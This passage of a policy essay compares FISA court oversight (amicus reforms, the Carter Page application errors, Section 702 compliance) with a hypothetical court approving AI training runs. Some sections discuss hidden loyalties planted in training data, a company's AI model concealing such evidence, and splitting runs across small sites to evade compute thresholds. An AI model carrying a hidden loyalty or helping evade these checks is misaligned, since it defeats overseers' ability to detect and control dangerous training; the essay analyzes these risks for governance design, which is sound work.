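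The visitors observe but do not argue. Their presence could still discourage a judge or government lawyer from treating a hearing as a formality, especially if half the visitors belong to the party out of power. To judge how hard the court pressed the government, they would also need to read the draft application and the staff's analysis.

### Proposals for a stronger opponent

The most popular reform in Congress came from Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to add their amendment to a surveillance bill. It would have brought amici into more of the most significant cases, including those that involve public officials, political candidates, religious or political organizations, or the media. The amici would have had access to the material they needed, including any evidence the government held that favored the target, and could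 have asked the court to send a legal question to a higher court. The government would have needed court-approved procedures to keep its filings accurate.

Congress never passed the underlying bill. Senators offered a later version, known as Lee-Welch, as an amendment to the bill that became RISAA, but Congress enacted RISAA without it. The access and accuracy rules would have addressed problems that the 2015 law did not, since an amicus who cannot see the favorable evidence can argue only about the law.

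The right to ask for an appeal is harder to grant. Article III limits courts to concrete disputes, so a person who appeals must have suffered an injury that the other side caused and that the court can remedy. The Congressional Research Service notes that an amicus meets none of these conditions. Even a right to demand that judges refer a question to a higher court could be unconstitutional, because it would give an adviser a party's powers. As a more modest option, the Service says Congress could let the Court of Review choose its own cases and let amici suggest which ones to take.

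Some critics want a permanent office to oppose the government, instead of an adviser whom a judge appoints for certain cases. Sweden's surveillance court, for example, has privacy representatives. A permanent office would see every application, including those that look routine, and would decide for itself which points to raise. Its staff would also remember what the government said in earlier cases. The workload would be manageable, since there were about five applications a week for wiretaps and searches in 2025.

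Much of that effort would go into requests that nobody would seriously dispute, and an extra lawyer in each case would add delay and another person who could leak. Agencies might also write more guarded drafts if they expected an adversary to read them. The most serious limitation is that the opponent could not speak to the target or investigate independently without revealing the surveillance, so they would have to work from the government's file, as the judge does.

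A permanent opposing lawyer is still worth having for large programs and unusual legal claims, where the dispute is mostly about the law and the file contains most of what the lawyer needs. For an individual wiretap, better access to the agency's records would probably help more than another advocate.

### Who would oppose a training run

None of these proposals concerns AI, but they help identify what a hearing on a training run would lack. Whether anyone argues against the company in the hypothetical application depends on what the government wants.

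| Situation | Who argues against the request | Who could appeal if the request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The company applies and the agency objects | The agency | The agency |
| The company applies and the agency agrees | Nobody, unless the court appoints someone | Nobody |
| The company and the government apply together | Nobody, unless the court appoints someone | Nobody |
| The government asks the court to make the company train a model | The company | The company |

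If the company and the agency disagree, the judge hears two well-informed sides, and either can appeal. The cloud computing case suggests that a company can win against the government even in secret proceedings. But a company's interests do not always match the public's. A phone company that resists a surveillance order also protects its customers' privacy, while an AI company that resists an agency's objection is usually arguing for more training. Its opposition helps guard against an overbearing government but does not protect the public from a reckless training run.

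The two cases in which nobody objects may be the common ones. A company would normally negotiate with the agency before applying, and once it had accepted the agency's conditions, both would ask the judge to approve the training run. In a joint project, the government might pay for the run and plan to use the model itself, so the officials who would normally object would be among the applicants.

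A training law could therefore require an amicus for every application that the agency supports. The FISA trigger would be a poor model, since a run can be dangerous without raising a new legal question. RISAA's limit on topics would be worse, because the amicus could not bring up hidden loyalties if the judge had not thought to list them among the issues. The court, not the agency, should choose the amicus, who should be free to raise any objection.

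The amicus still could not appeal an approval. Congress could borrow the Congressional Research Service's option and let the Court of Review examine any approval on its own initiative, starting with joint projects. Congress could also require the court to publish a notice of each application. FISA already lets outsiders ask to file a brief, but this is of little use to people who don't know a case exists. With public notice, rival companies, state governments and researchers could send objections, and the court could still keep sensitive details secret.

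Congressional visitors would matter more here than in an ordinary wiretap case. If the president supported a joint project, the six legislators from the other party might be the only people at the hearing with a political reason to oppose it. They could question officials afterwards and propose legislation, but they could not block the training run themselves.

A 60-day review, as in Section 702 cases, would lengthen the hypothetical 116-day training run by about half. The company could avoid most of this delay by filing early, since it would plan the run long before the chips were ready.

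### What a technical amicus would need to see

A lawyer could test whether the application met the statute's requirements, but most of the dangers would lie in the data, the code and the forecasts. The surveillance court's panel includes four computer security specialists, but none of them was among the five people appointed in 2024. A training court would need to appoint technical experts routinely.

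The expert would first have to confirm that the chips would run the same program described to the judge. That means reading the code and the run's settings, and checking that the keyholders had signed that exact version. The expert would also need records of who had changed the program, who still could, and who had approved each change.

The expert could not adequately check the training data by reading a sample. If someone had planted a hidden loyalty in one document out of every million, a random sample of 10,000 documents would have a 99 percent chance of containing none of them. The sample would need about three million documents to have a 95 percent chance of including even one, and the expert would still have to recognize it. The expert would need software that can search the whole collection, along with records of where each part came from and who added it. If the expert used the company's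 own AI model to search, a loyalty hidden in that model could cause it to miss the evidence.

Companies also shape a model after its initial training by rewarding some answers and discouraging others. The expert would need the instructions and scoring rules for that stage, since a developer could introduce a loyalty there even if the original data were clean.

To assess the forecasts, the expert would need the previous model and the company's complete test results, including tests abandoned or left out of the application. This material corresponds to the evidence in the target's favor that the Lee-Leahy amendment would have let amici see. The company should also let the expert choose and run new tests, which could take place on the company's own machines to reduce the risk of someone stealing the model. For a joint project, the expert would also need to see the drafts and messages exchanged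 by the company and the government, and any objections from their staff.

An expert reviewing a training run could investigate more freely than an amicus in a wiretap case. With no suspect to tip off, the expert could interview engineers, visit the data center and ask outside researchers about the methods. A company's lawyers would owe the court a duty of candor in a one-sided hearing, but they may not know what the engineers have done, and interviewing the engineers directly would partly make up for that.

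The expert's appointment would also have to last longer. In the 2025 Section 702 review, the appointment ended on the day the judge's ruling was due. A training run has barely begun at that point, and much of the useful evidence appears during the run. The expert would need to stay until the final checkpoint, with access to the partly trained model and the right to ask the judge to pause training.

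Finding independent experts might be the hardest part. Few people outside the leading AI companies have worked on a training run of this size, and many of those who have own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. The court could require experts to disclose such interests and could appoint two with different backgrounds. It would face the same difficulty that Goitein sees in choosing former officials to question the government, which is that the people who understand the work best have often spent their careers with the applicant.

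## False and missing facts in the Carter Page applications

Government lawyers must tell the surveillance court every material fact they know, but most of what they know about a case comes from FBI agents. In 2016 and 2017, agents gave the lawyers an incomplete and partly false account of Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign, and four judges in turn approved surveillance of him. The errors became known mainly because the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Inspector General, compared the applications with the FBI's records.

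### Four applications and four approvals

The FBI opened an investigation code-named Crossfire Hurricane on 31 July 2016 to find out whether anyone in the Trump campaign was coordinating with Russia. A friendly government had reported that George Papadopoulos, another campaign adviser, had suggested Russia might help by anonymously releasing information damaging to Hillary Clinton. In August the agents discussed wiretapping Page, but they did not go ahead then because lawyers at the FBI, the Justice Department or both wanted more evidence that he was a Russian agent.

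On 19 September the team received six reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. Fusion GPS, an investigative firm in Washington, had hired him to research Trump's ties to Russia. The agents went back to the FBI's lawyers about a wiretap the same day. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) concluded that Steele's reports played a "central and essential role" in the decision to apply for one.

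The first application described Russia's interference in the election, the remark by Papadopoulos, and Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers. It also quoted Page telling an FBI informant that certain Russians had given him an "open checkbook" to fund a think tank. Only Steele's reports supported the claim that Page was coordinating with Russia on the election. The reports alleged that he had secretly met two powerful Russians in Moscow, including Igor Sechin, the head of the energy company Rosneft. They also alleged that he was a go-between for Paul Manafort, then the campaign manager, in a conspiracy with the Kremlin.

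More senior officials than usual read this application before it went to the court. One of them, Stuart Evans of the Justice Department, kept asking whether Steele's client had a political motive. Because of his questions, the application included a footnote in which the FBI "speculates" that the client wanted material to discredit Trump's campaign, so the judge had some warning about the source.

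| Filed | Justice Department official who approved it | Some of what the FBI knew but left out |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2016 | Sally Yates | Page's earlier work with the CIA, and denials he and Papadopoulos made to informants |
| 12 January 2017 | Sally Yates | Doubts about Steele's judgment among people who had worked with him |
| 7 April 2017 | Dana Boente | Contradictions between Steele and his main source |
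| 29 June 2017 | Rod Rosenstein | A reminder from the CIA about its relationship with Page |

A different judge handled each application. Together the orders allowed about eleven months of surveillance, ending on 22 September 2017.

### What the agents left out

The Inspector General counted 17 significant errors or omissions. Seven were in the first application, and the FBI repeated them in all three renewals. Together, the renewals added ten more. At least 13 of the 17 were omissions.

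One of the most serious omissions concerned Page's relationship with the CIA, which the published report calls only "another U.S. government agency". The CIA had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. During that relationship he told the agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers, and a CIA employee judged that he had been candid about one of them. The application cited Page's contacts with that officer as evidence that he worked for Russia, but did not mention that he had told the CIA about them.

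The CIA had explained this relationship to the FBI in an August 2016 memorandum, which the Justice Department lawyer drafting the application did not have. In late September, the lawyer asked the case agent whether Page had ever worked with the CIA. The agent replied that the relationship was "dated" and "outside scope", and placed it in 2004 to 2007.

The applications also exaggerated Steele's record by describing his earlier reporting as "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The FBI agent who handled Steele told the Inspector General that he would not have approved that wording, because most of the reporting had not been corroborated and prosecutors had never used it in a criminal proceeding. The FBI never corroborated any of Steele's specific allegations about Page.

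In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account undercut Steele's reports. The source did not recall discussing WikiLeaks with the person to whom Steele attributed the conspiracy claim, and had not told Steele in July 2016 that Page had met Sechin. In the next two renewal applications, the FBI told the judges that it had met the source to corroborate Steele's reporting and had found the source "truthful and cooperative", but did not say that the source had contradicted Steele. Each statement could pass a check for accuracy, but together they wrongly suggested that the interview had supported Steele's reports.

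In the spring of 2017, Page told reporters that he had helped US agencies in the past. The FBI supervisor who was to swear to the last renewal application wanted to know definitely whether this was true before signing. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, asked a CIA liaison officer, who replied by email that Page had, or still had, a relationship with the CIA and referred him to the August 2016 memorandum. Clinesmith forwarded the reply, without his own questions, to the Justice Department lawyer, who saw no need to pursue the matter. Clinesmith then added the words "not a source" to the email and sent the altered version to the supervisor, who relied on it and signed.

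Clinesmith pleaded guilty in August 2020 to making a false statement, though he said he had believed the added words were true. Judge Boasberg, who by then also presided over the surveillance court, sentenced him to a year's probation. The supervisor had asked for the facts because he had to swear to them, as the law intends, but this could not protect him from a colleague who falsified the answer.

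### Political bias

The Inspector General found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias influenced the FBI's decision to open the investigation or to seek the wiretap, though Trump's supporters suspected that the FBI had targeted Page for political reasons. Peter Strzok, who took part in opening the investigation, had exchanged messages hostile to Trump with an FBI lawyer, but a more senior official made the decision to open it after several days of discussion.

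The Inspector General found no evidence of intentional misconduct by the case agents, but they did not give him a satisfactory explanation for the errors either. His findings do not clear them of blame, because he could not determine whether the errors resulted from gross negligence or intentional misconduct, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ watchdog finds ‘significant lapse’ in how FBI follows important FISA evidence*.

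All 17 errors made the case against Page look stronger. Carelessness would normally also produce some mistakes in Page's favor, although the Inspector General was looking especially for evidence the agents had withheld. Confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits one's beliefs, could explain the pattern without any political motive. Several agents said they had not thought the missing facts were important. The Inspector General suspected that they had substituted their own judgment for the court's, which even an honest agent can do.

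### How the court responded

The court could not correct errors it did not know about. In July 2018 the Justice Department told the judges about some information it had left out on Steele's motives, but it still defended the applications. It cited the interview with Steele's main source as further corroboration, but had not yet learned what the source had actually told the FBI.

After the Inspector General uncovered the altered email, the government reported it to the court. The presiding judge, Rosemary Collyer, responded with an order dated 5 December 2019, which Georgetown Law's *Document Links* summarizes. On 17 December, eight days after the Inspector General published his report, Collyer issued a public rebuke. She wrote that the errors cast doubt on the reliability of other FBI applications, and she gave the government until 10 January to explain how it would prevent further errors.

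By then the Justice Department had conceded that the evidence in at least the last two of the four applications did not establish probable cause. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* (2020) records that the government took no position on whether the first two orders were valid. The FBI agreed to sequester the information collected under all four. The court demanded to know who could still see the material and why the FBI could lawfully keep it, since using information from unauthorized surveillance can be a crime. More than two years after the surveillance of Page ended, FBI director Christopher Wray agreed that there had been illegal surveillance, according to the Washington Examiner.

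In January 2020 the court appointed David Kris, a former Justice Department official on its amicus panel, to assess the FBI's planned reforms. Some Republicans objected because he had publicly defended the Page applications. Kris nevertheless told the court that the FBI's plan was insufficient. He recommended that field agents who knew the case, rather than supervisors at headquarters, swear to each application, and that the government review more applications for accuracy and completeness. In March the court barred officials under disciplinary or criminal review over their FISA work from helping to prepare applications.

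The court responded firmly to the errors, but only after someone else found them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still lists the accuracy case that Collyer opened as ongoing. Donohue says that policing omissions and misrepresentations by the executive branch is a growing part of the court's work, and that Congress did not envision this role in 1978.

### The 2002 complaint

The court had complained about false applications long before the Page case. In May 2002, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2002) ruled on a Justice Department request to relax the "wall", the rules that separated intelligence investigations from criminal ones. Its opinion criticized errors in about 75 earlier applications, and many of the errors concerned whether the FBI was keeping the two kinds of investigation apart. When the opinion became public that August, *Secret Court Rebuffs Ashcroft* (Eggen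 and Schmidt, 2002) reported on some of these applications, including one signed by the FBI's director, Louis Freeh.

In March 2001, the government admitted similar errors in another series of applications. It had told the court that separate squads were handling the intelligence and criminal investigations. In fact, all the agents belonged to one squad, and the supervisor of both investigations screened all the intercepts, according to the passage quoted in *Secret Court Says F.B.I. Aides Misled Judges in 75 Cases*. The judges could not have discovered this by reading the applications more closely.

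The court barred one FBI agent from submitting sworn statements to it. In April 2001 the FBI adopted the Woods Procedures, named after the FBI lawyer who drafted them, to make its applications "scrupulously accurate". An agent must keep a Woods file with a document supporting each factual claim, and a supervisor must check the file before the application goes to the court.

When a claim comes from an informant, the Woods Procedures require the agent to show that the application repeats it accurately, but not to find independent evidence that it is true. Steele's allegations about Page could meet this requirement even though the FBI had not corroborated them. A Woods file also cannot reveal that the agent left out an important fact, because it contains support only for the claims in the application.

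### What the Woods audits found

After the Page report, the Inspector General looked for similar problems in other cases. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) described the first results, from 29 applications concerning US persons at eight FBI field offices. The FBI could not find the Woods files for four of the applications, and for three of those it did not know whether a file had ever existed. Auditors found problems in all 25 remaining files, averaging about 20 per application, with roughly 65 in the worst. Some agents had checked only the new claims in renewal applications, although the rules required them to recheck the old ones too.

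The FBI had already received similar warnings. Horowitz examined earlier internal reviews of 42 applications from the same offices and counted about 390 problems in 39 of those applications. FBI headquarters had used the reports to confirm that offices were doing the reviews, but had not studied the combined results to see whether the Woods Procedures worked. The offices also knew in advance which applications the reviewers would check, so agents had time to look for missing documents.

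The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives the final figures. After its own review, the Justice Department told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. The Woods files did not adequately support another 209 claims, though the FBI later found evidence for them elsewhere. The FBI also checked its files for more than 7,000 applications filed since 2015, and at least 183 of those files were missing or incomplete.

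That is a rate of about 2.6 percent. Among the 29 applications the auditors chose, the FBI could not find four files, or 14 percent. If the true rate were 2.6 percent, a random sample of 29 would have four or more missing files less than 1 percent of the time. The auditors did not choose at random, and the FBI's check covered a wider range of applications, but the difference is still a reason to doubt that the FBI's count was complete. The Inspector General also considered 183 a minimum.

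The Justice Department replied that only four of the errors were material, meaning they could have influenced a judge's finding of probable cause, and that none of the 209 had undermined such a finding. Many of the others were trivial, including 38 typographical errors and 42 wrong dates. One application misquoted "I'll be ready" as "will be ready".

But the department was judging its own applications, and it classified some surprising errors as harmless. One application stated that the target had returned from the country the FBI was worried about, but the Woods file named a country on another continent. The four errors the department considered material were more serious. One application reported that the target had expressed support for an organization but omitted evidence that the target had said so to provoke the police. Another described support for a specific group when the evidence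 showed only support for a cause.

The four material errors were in three of the 29 applications, or about 10 percent. If the sample had been random, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 2 to 27 percent. The FBI filed 3,399 applications concerning US persons over those five years, so even 2 percent of them would be nearly 70.

The audits show that poor record-keeping was common, but not that the Page case was typical. The Justice Department did not conclude that errors had invalidated the order for any of the 29 applications, but the Inspector General did not look for omitted facts or decide which errors were material. Such an audit would have missed most of the problems in the Page applications, so nobody knows how often agents left out facts as important as Page's work with the CIA.

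### Safeguards since 2019

Wray ordered more than 40 changes in response to the Page report, including new checklists, training and a larger role for FBI lawyers. In July 2021 the FBI made field agents responsible for swearing to most applications, as Kris had recommended. It also extended the Woods Procedures to requests for business records and for the numbers a phone dials. Attorney General William Barr authorized an FBI office to audit compliance.

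The most useful change may be the completeness reviews that Justice Department lawyers began in May 2020, in which they search the FBI's records for important facts that an agent left out of an application. The department described these reviews as slow but already useful. According to the Inspector General, they cover only a sample of applications and can take place after the court has approved the surveillance. The department also planned to stop telling field offices in advance which applications it would check for accuracy.

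RISAA also restricts the use of political research such as Steele's. An application may include information that comes solely from a political organization, or that one funded, only if it names the organization and independent evidence supports the information. This helps only if agents find out who paid, and in the Page case the FBI never pressed Steele about who was funding his work.

There is little public evidence about whether these safeguards have reduced errors. All 29 applications in the audit were older than the reforms, so its results cannot show any improvement. The Inspector General closed five of the audit's ten recommendations because the new policies were satisfactory, but agents can fail to follow a policy for years, as they did with the Woods Procedures. A better test would repeat the audit on a random sample of recent applications and search the FBI's records for facts the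 applications left out.

### Why omissions get past a judge

In the Page case, reviewers caught a weak argument but not missing facts. In August 2016, lawyers saw that the FBI did not have enough evidence and declined to go ahead. In October, they had Steele's allegations and Page's public denials, and the application passed every review. They did not have the CIA's account of Page or his recorded denials to an FBI informant.

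A numerical example makes the effect clearer, although probable cause has no fixed percentage. Suppose a judge concludes from an application that there is a 60 percent chance that the target is a foreign agent, which is odds of 3 to 2. The FBI has left out a fact that is four times as likely to be true of an innocent person as of an agent. Including it would divide the odds by four:

(3/2) ÷ 4 = 3/8, or about 27 percent

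The judge cannot get from 60 to 27 percent by reading the application more carefully. A judge who suspects that some applications omit facts could demand stronger evidence in every case, but that would burden careful agents as much as careless ones.

Still, the judges could have asked more questions. The claim that Page was coordinating with Russia depended entirely on one outside source, and the judges could read in the application that the source's client might have a political motive. A judge could have asked what other evidence the FBI had for the Moscow meetings, and the FBI had none. The Inspector General declined to guess whether complete applications would have changed any judge's decision.

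Questioning is more effective if the judge can question someone other than the applicant. If the court's staff had been able to ask the CIA directly about its relationship with Page, the case agent's false answer and Clinesmith's altered email would not have deceived them. Requiring senior officials to sign the applications added little protection, because they relied on the same incomplete account as the judge.

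Audits can discourage omissions if agents expect the auditors to find them. Before the reforms, each of the FBI's 56 field offices had to review at least one application a year, and the Justice Department reviewed at least one from each of 25 to 30 offices. That was about one review for every eight applications concerning US persons. But the reviewers checked whether the statements in the application were supported, so an agent who left out an awkward fact had little reason to fear a review.

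### Checking what a company says about a training run

A judge ruling on an AI training run would face the same problem, because the company would know far more than the court and would be asking for permission worth billions of dollars. The court could rely less on the company by getting evidence from people and equipment the company does not control.

| Claim by the company | Independent evidence | What could remain hidden |
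|---|---|---|
| How many chips it will use | The manufacturer's sales records and a count at the data center | Chips rented elsewhere or bought through another company |
| How much calculation it has done | Electricity meters and logs signed by the chips | Which model the calculations trained |
| What its current model can do | Tests by an outside evaluator with full access | Abilities the tests do not reveal, and those of the next model |
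| Why it wants the new model | Internal messages and interviews with staff | Plans that nobody wrote down or disclosed |
| How it will use the model | None before the model exists | A later change of plan or of leadership |

The court could use electricity consumption to check the hypothetical run of 10²⁷ operations. If each of the 100,000 chips used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the data center would draw 140 megawatts and use about 390 gigawatt-hours over 116 days. The court could get the actual figure from the utility. Much higher consumption would suggest undeclared chips or a longer run.

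The meter would not show what the chips were calculating. After finishing the approved run, the company could do a secret run of 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days and claim that the chips were serving customers. To rule this out, an auditor would need records of which program ran on which chips. If the company's own software produced those records, they would have the same weakness as a Woods file, since they would show only that the application matched the company's paperwork. Logs that each chip signs with a key the company cannot read or change would be stronger evidence.

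In the Page applications, the FBI described its interview with Steele's source but left out the part that hurt its case. A company could likewise tell the judge that an independent evaluator had completed its tests and found the staff cooperative, without mentioning the results. The evaluator should therefore send the full report directly to the court, along with a list of any tests the company refused to allow.

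No instrument can measure intent. The chip count and test results may be accurate even if a chief executive plans to use the model to seize power. Employees might know about the plan, so the court would need a confidential way for them to report it and the power to protect them from retaliation. Future use is even harder to assess, because a company might sincerely promise to use a model safely and later come under new leadership. A judge cannot verify such a promise in advance and could only attach conditions to the approval.

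Penalties for false statements would help, but they would have to be large. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that SB 53, California's frontier AI law, prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for violations. Suppose a training run is worth $1 billion to a company, and leaving out a bad test result raises the chance of approval by one percentage point. The omission is then worth $10 million on average, so the company would profit even if it were certain to be caught and fined the maximum. The threat of losing permission to train, or of prosecution for the person who swore to the application, would be a stronger deterrent.

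### Training spread over many sites

Checks on compute work best when the chips are in one large data center, which inspectors can find using satellite images and electricity grid data. Rahman examined whether a developer could avoid detection by splitting a training run across many small sites.

Normally, chips training the same model exchange data constantly over very fast connections. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine compressed summaries of their changes. In theory, this could work over internet connections of less than 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than those in a modern data center.

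Rahman simulated a developer who keeps each site to at most 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, or their equivalent. The strictest proposal he considered would require registration above that limit. In the simulation, the developer could reach 10²⁴ operations with two sites and $1.6 million of hardware, and 10²⁵ with 34 sites and about $31 million. Reaching 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

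These totals account for the losses from slow communication, but small sites also have too little memory for a model of the most efficient size, so the developer must train a smaller one for longer. After Rahman adjusts for this, the 10²⁶ run produces a model only about as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in a single data center. Under a 10²⁶ threshold, the developer could train an equally good model openly without permission, so it would have little reason to hide the run in small sites. Evasion is a much greater problem for rules with low thresholds.

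A law that did not require small clusters to register would leave easier ways to cheat, such as using fewer, larger sites, which would lose less efficiency. Rahman cites an estimate that 23 large data centers connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable could train one model together. Satellites would show all 23 buildings, but not that they were working on the same model. A company could describe one site accurately to the court and leave out the other 22. Even if inspectors visited a second site, they might be unable to prove that it was part of the same training run.

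To find such runs, Rahman recommends tracking chips, examining companies' accounts, and encouraging employees to report violations. Registration rules should also cover a cluster's total memory, not just its speed, because older chips with plenty of memory can be the best choice for hidden runs. In the simulation, the cheapest way to match the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used 625 sites with 50 Nvidia A100 chips each. The A100 is older and slower than the H100, so each site stayed within the limit on computing speed while holding a much larger model than 16 H100s could.

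## What happens after approval

A surveillance order usually comes with conditions, such as limits on who may search the collected messages and a date by which the agency must delete them. The court has no inspectors to send into the FBI or the NSA, so it learns of most violations from the Justice Department. Its influence after approval therefore depends on the agencies reporting their own mistakes and correcting them when a judge objects. It also depends on the executive branch coming to the court at all, which it did not do for some of its most far-reaching surveillance after September 11, 2001.

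### The program outside the court

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized STELLARWIND, under which the NSA intercepted calls and internet messages without orders from the FISA court. FISA made such surveillance a crime unless a statute allowed it. The administration argued that the president's constitutional powers and Congress's authorization of military force after the September 11 attacks allowed him to order it. In early 2002 officials told the court's presiding judge about the program, but the other judges went on approving individual wiretaps without knowing about it.

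The president could bypass the court because the companies that carried the messages cooperated. They accepted, in place of a judge's order, the government's written assurance that the program was lawful. The judges could review only the applications they received, so even strict review could not stop a program the government did not submit.

After *The New York Times* revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, Robertson resigned from the court. Associates told *The Washington Post* that he feared the program had tainted the court's work, since agents could use what they learned from warrantless wiretaps to apply for warrants.

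The government then brought more of the program to the court. In January 2007 a judge accepted a broad reading of FISA that covered the interception of calls and emails. When the government asked to renew the resulting orders in the spring, a different judge rejected a central part of that reading. Congress passed a temporary law in August and Section 702 the next year, which wrote parts of STELLARWIND into statute, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*.

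The 2008 law also protected the companies from lawsuits over their earlier help. Because they owed no damages for following the president instead of the statute, a company facing the same request today has less reason to insist on a court order.

### Violations, corrections and renewals

Court approval did not ensure that the agency followed the court's rules. The order for the NSA's bulk phone records allowed analysts to search only for numbers they had good reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been automatically comparing new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met that standard.

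Walton, who was handling the case, wrote in March that the NSA had "frequently and systemically violated" the privacy rules. For the next six months, the agency kept collecting the records but needed the court's approval for each search, unless someone's life was in imminent danger. In September, after the NSA had reviewed its systems, Walton again let analysts choose which numbers to search.

Two years later the government disclosed a problem with the NSA's "upstream" collection, which takes messages from the internet's main cables. One intercepted item could contain many messages, including some between people inside the United States. In October 2011 Judge John Bates estimated that the NSA was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about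 a major collection program.

Bates held that the NSA's rules for this material violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment, and he gave the government 30 days to fix them or stop the affected collection. The NSA separated the riskiest items and shortened the time it kept them. Bates approved the new rules in November, and collection continued throughout.

A judge got a larger concession by withholding approval. In October 2016 the government reported that NSA analysts had broken the rules by searching upstream material for Americans' messages. The court twice put off its decision on the yearly certifications, while the old ones stayed in force. In March 2017 the NSA gave up collecting messages that only mentioned a target, and the court approved the rest of the program in April. Congress has since banned such collection, according to the statutory text quoted in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance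 Court's March 2025 opinion.

The FBI's violations mostly concern searches of messages that the government has already collected. In October 2018 Boasberg found that agents had run large numbers of improper searches. In one case they used more than 70,000 identifiers, such as email addresses, linked to people with access to FBI buildings and systems. The FBI also kept no separate record of its searches for information about Americans. Boasberg refused to approve the FBI's rules as written, and the government appealed. In July 2019 the Court of Review agreed with him that the law required such records, and the FBI changed its rules. The public learned of the dispute only in October 2019, when the government declassified both opinions (Benger, Chertoff et al., *Summary*, 2019).

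Other improper searches came to light later, including searches for protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign (Brennan Center, *FISA Section 702*, 2026). In 2022 the surveillance court warned that it might sharply limit the number of FBI employees with access to the raw data. EFF (2023), a digital rights group, argued that the court's handling of these searches was nothing like how ordinary federal courts had treated the same questions.

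The measured error rate has since fallen. According to the March 2025 opinion, 4.2 percent of the FBI searches checked in the review discussed in April 2024 lacked a proper basis, compared with 0.9 percent (171 of 19,364) in the latest review. Rates varied widely between offices. In one FBI division, reviewers faulted 46 of 396 searches, or nearly 12 percent.

### The FBI's filtering tool

These error rates cover only the searches that the FBI recorded. Under RISAA, an agent who wants to search for an American's communications must write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department then audits the search. The March 2025 opinion describes an FBI tool whose searches did not go through this process.

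An agent viewing a foreign target's messages could open a list of everyone who had communicated with the target, pick a name and read that person's messages. If the person was American, the agent had in effect searched for an American's communications. In September 2024 the judge ordered the government to investigate whether using the list counted as a search. The Justice Department answered in February 2025 that it did, but the department had no access to historical data that would show whether the searches had followed the rules.

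The FBI switched off the tool and promised to notify the court if it turned the tool back on. The judge approved the program for another year on 18 March, eight days after the government's last letter on the subject.

Other problems in the same opinion ended similarly. In one, a coding error in a 2020 software update stopped an FBI system from deleting old emails and chats, and the bureau improperly kept about 72 million items. FBI personnel opened 130,514 of them after their deletion date, and the bureau passed on information from such items 193 times. By December 2024 the bureau had deleted all but 380. No official had decided to break the deletion rule, and the judge who approved it could not have seen the fault by reading the FBI's procedures.

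The judge also questioned an NSA system that searched Section 702 material for identifiers chosen under a presidential order, which defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. When the judge asked whether the NSA could suspend these searches, the government replied that doing so would "significantly degrade" its intelligence reports. The government later concluded that the searches were lawful because internal policies kept them within FISA's limits. The judge did not think the evidence fully supported this, but asked for more information instead of ordering the searches to stop.

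The court concluded that "on balance" the agencies were likely to follow the rules. Its opinion ends with 18 further requirements, most of them for the government to file reports.

### The ruling of March 2026

A year later a judge again objected to filtering tools. The ruling of 17 March 2026 is still secret, so public knowledge of it comes mainly from press reports and from officials and senators who have described it. According to Nextgov/FCW, *The New York Times* reported that the judge treated narrowing a set of messages to those of one American as a search for that American, subject to all the legal limits on such searches. The agencies would have to rebuild their tools, but the judge renewed the program for a year.

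The government describes the ruling more mildly. In unclassified talking points obtained by Nextgov/FCW, officials wrote that the court had found that their approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies", and that they were working to understand how the order would affect intelligence operations. The government had until 16 April to correct the problems or appeal. Three days before that deadline, Wyden (2026) wrote to colleagues that the court had found "major compliance problems" and that the administration had not fixed them. The Justice Department chose to appeal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026).

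The Brennan Center considers the tools proof that the FBI and the Justice Department cannot police themselves. Relying on press reports, it writes that the FBI replaced the tool it shut down in 2025 with a similar one, this time apparently with the department's approval, and that the NSA and the CIA also used such tools.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* summarizes a more favorable report that year by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Officials did not at first regard filtering as a separate search. After the Justice Department concluded that it was one, the FBI began to record and restrict each use of the filtering tool as if it were several searches. The staff found that the FBI followed the newest search rules 98.5 percent of the time and that its searches for Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. They worried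 that agents might now be avoiding legitimate searches.

Both accounts may be correct, since the board's staff describe a repaired FBI tool and the ruling reportedly also covers tools at other agencies. But a compliance rate based on recorded searches says little about a tool that leaves no record. Suppose the FBI recorded 7,400 searches and broke the rules in 1.5 percent of them, or 111. If agents also made 2,000 unrecorded searches, each of those broke the rule that requires a record:

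(111 + 2,000) ÷ (7,400 + 2,000) ≈ 22 percent

The true compliance rate would then be about 78 percent, although the official figure would still be 98.5 percent. The 2,000 is hypothetical, and the real number may be much smaller. The Brennan Center thinks nobody will ever know the real number for 2024.

The official totals also don't show changes in who the FBI searches for. In a second letter in June, Wyden (2026) wrote that searches in the category that includes politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI had refused to explain why. The FBI's deputy director must approve these searches. According to the April letter, the Justice Department's inspector general asked the FBI to keep a list of all such requests, including those the deputy director rejects. The FBI declined, saying this would take additional resources.

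### A law that lapsed while its program continued

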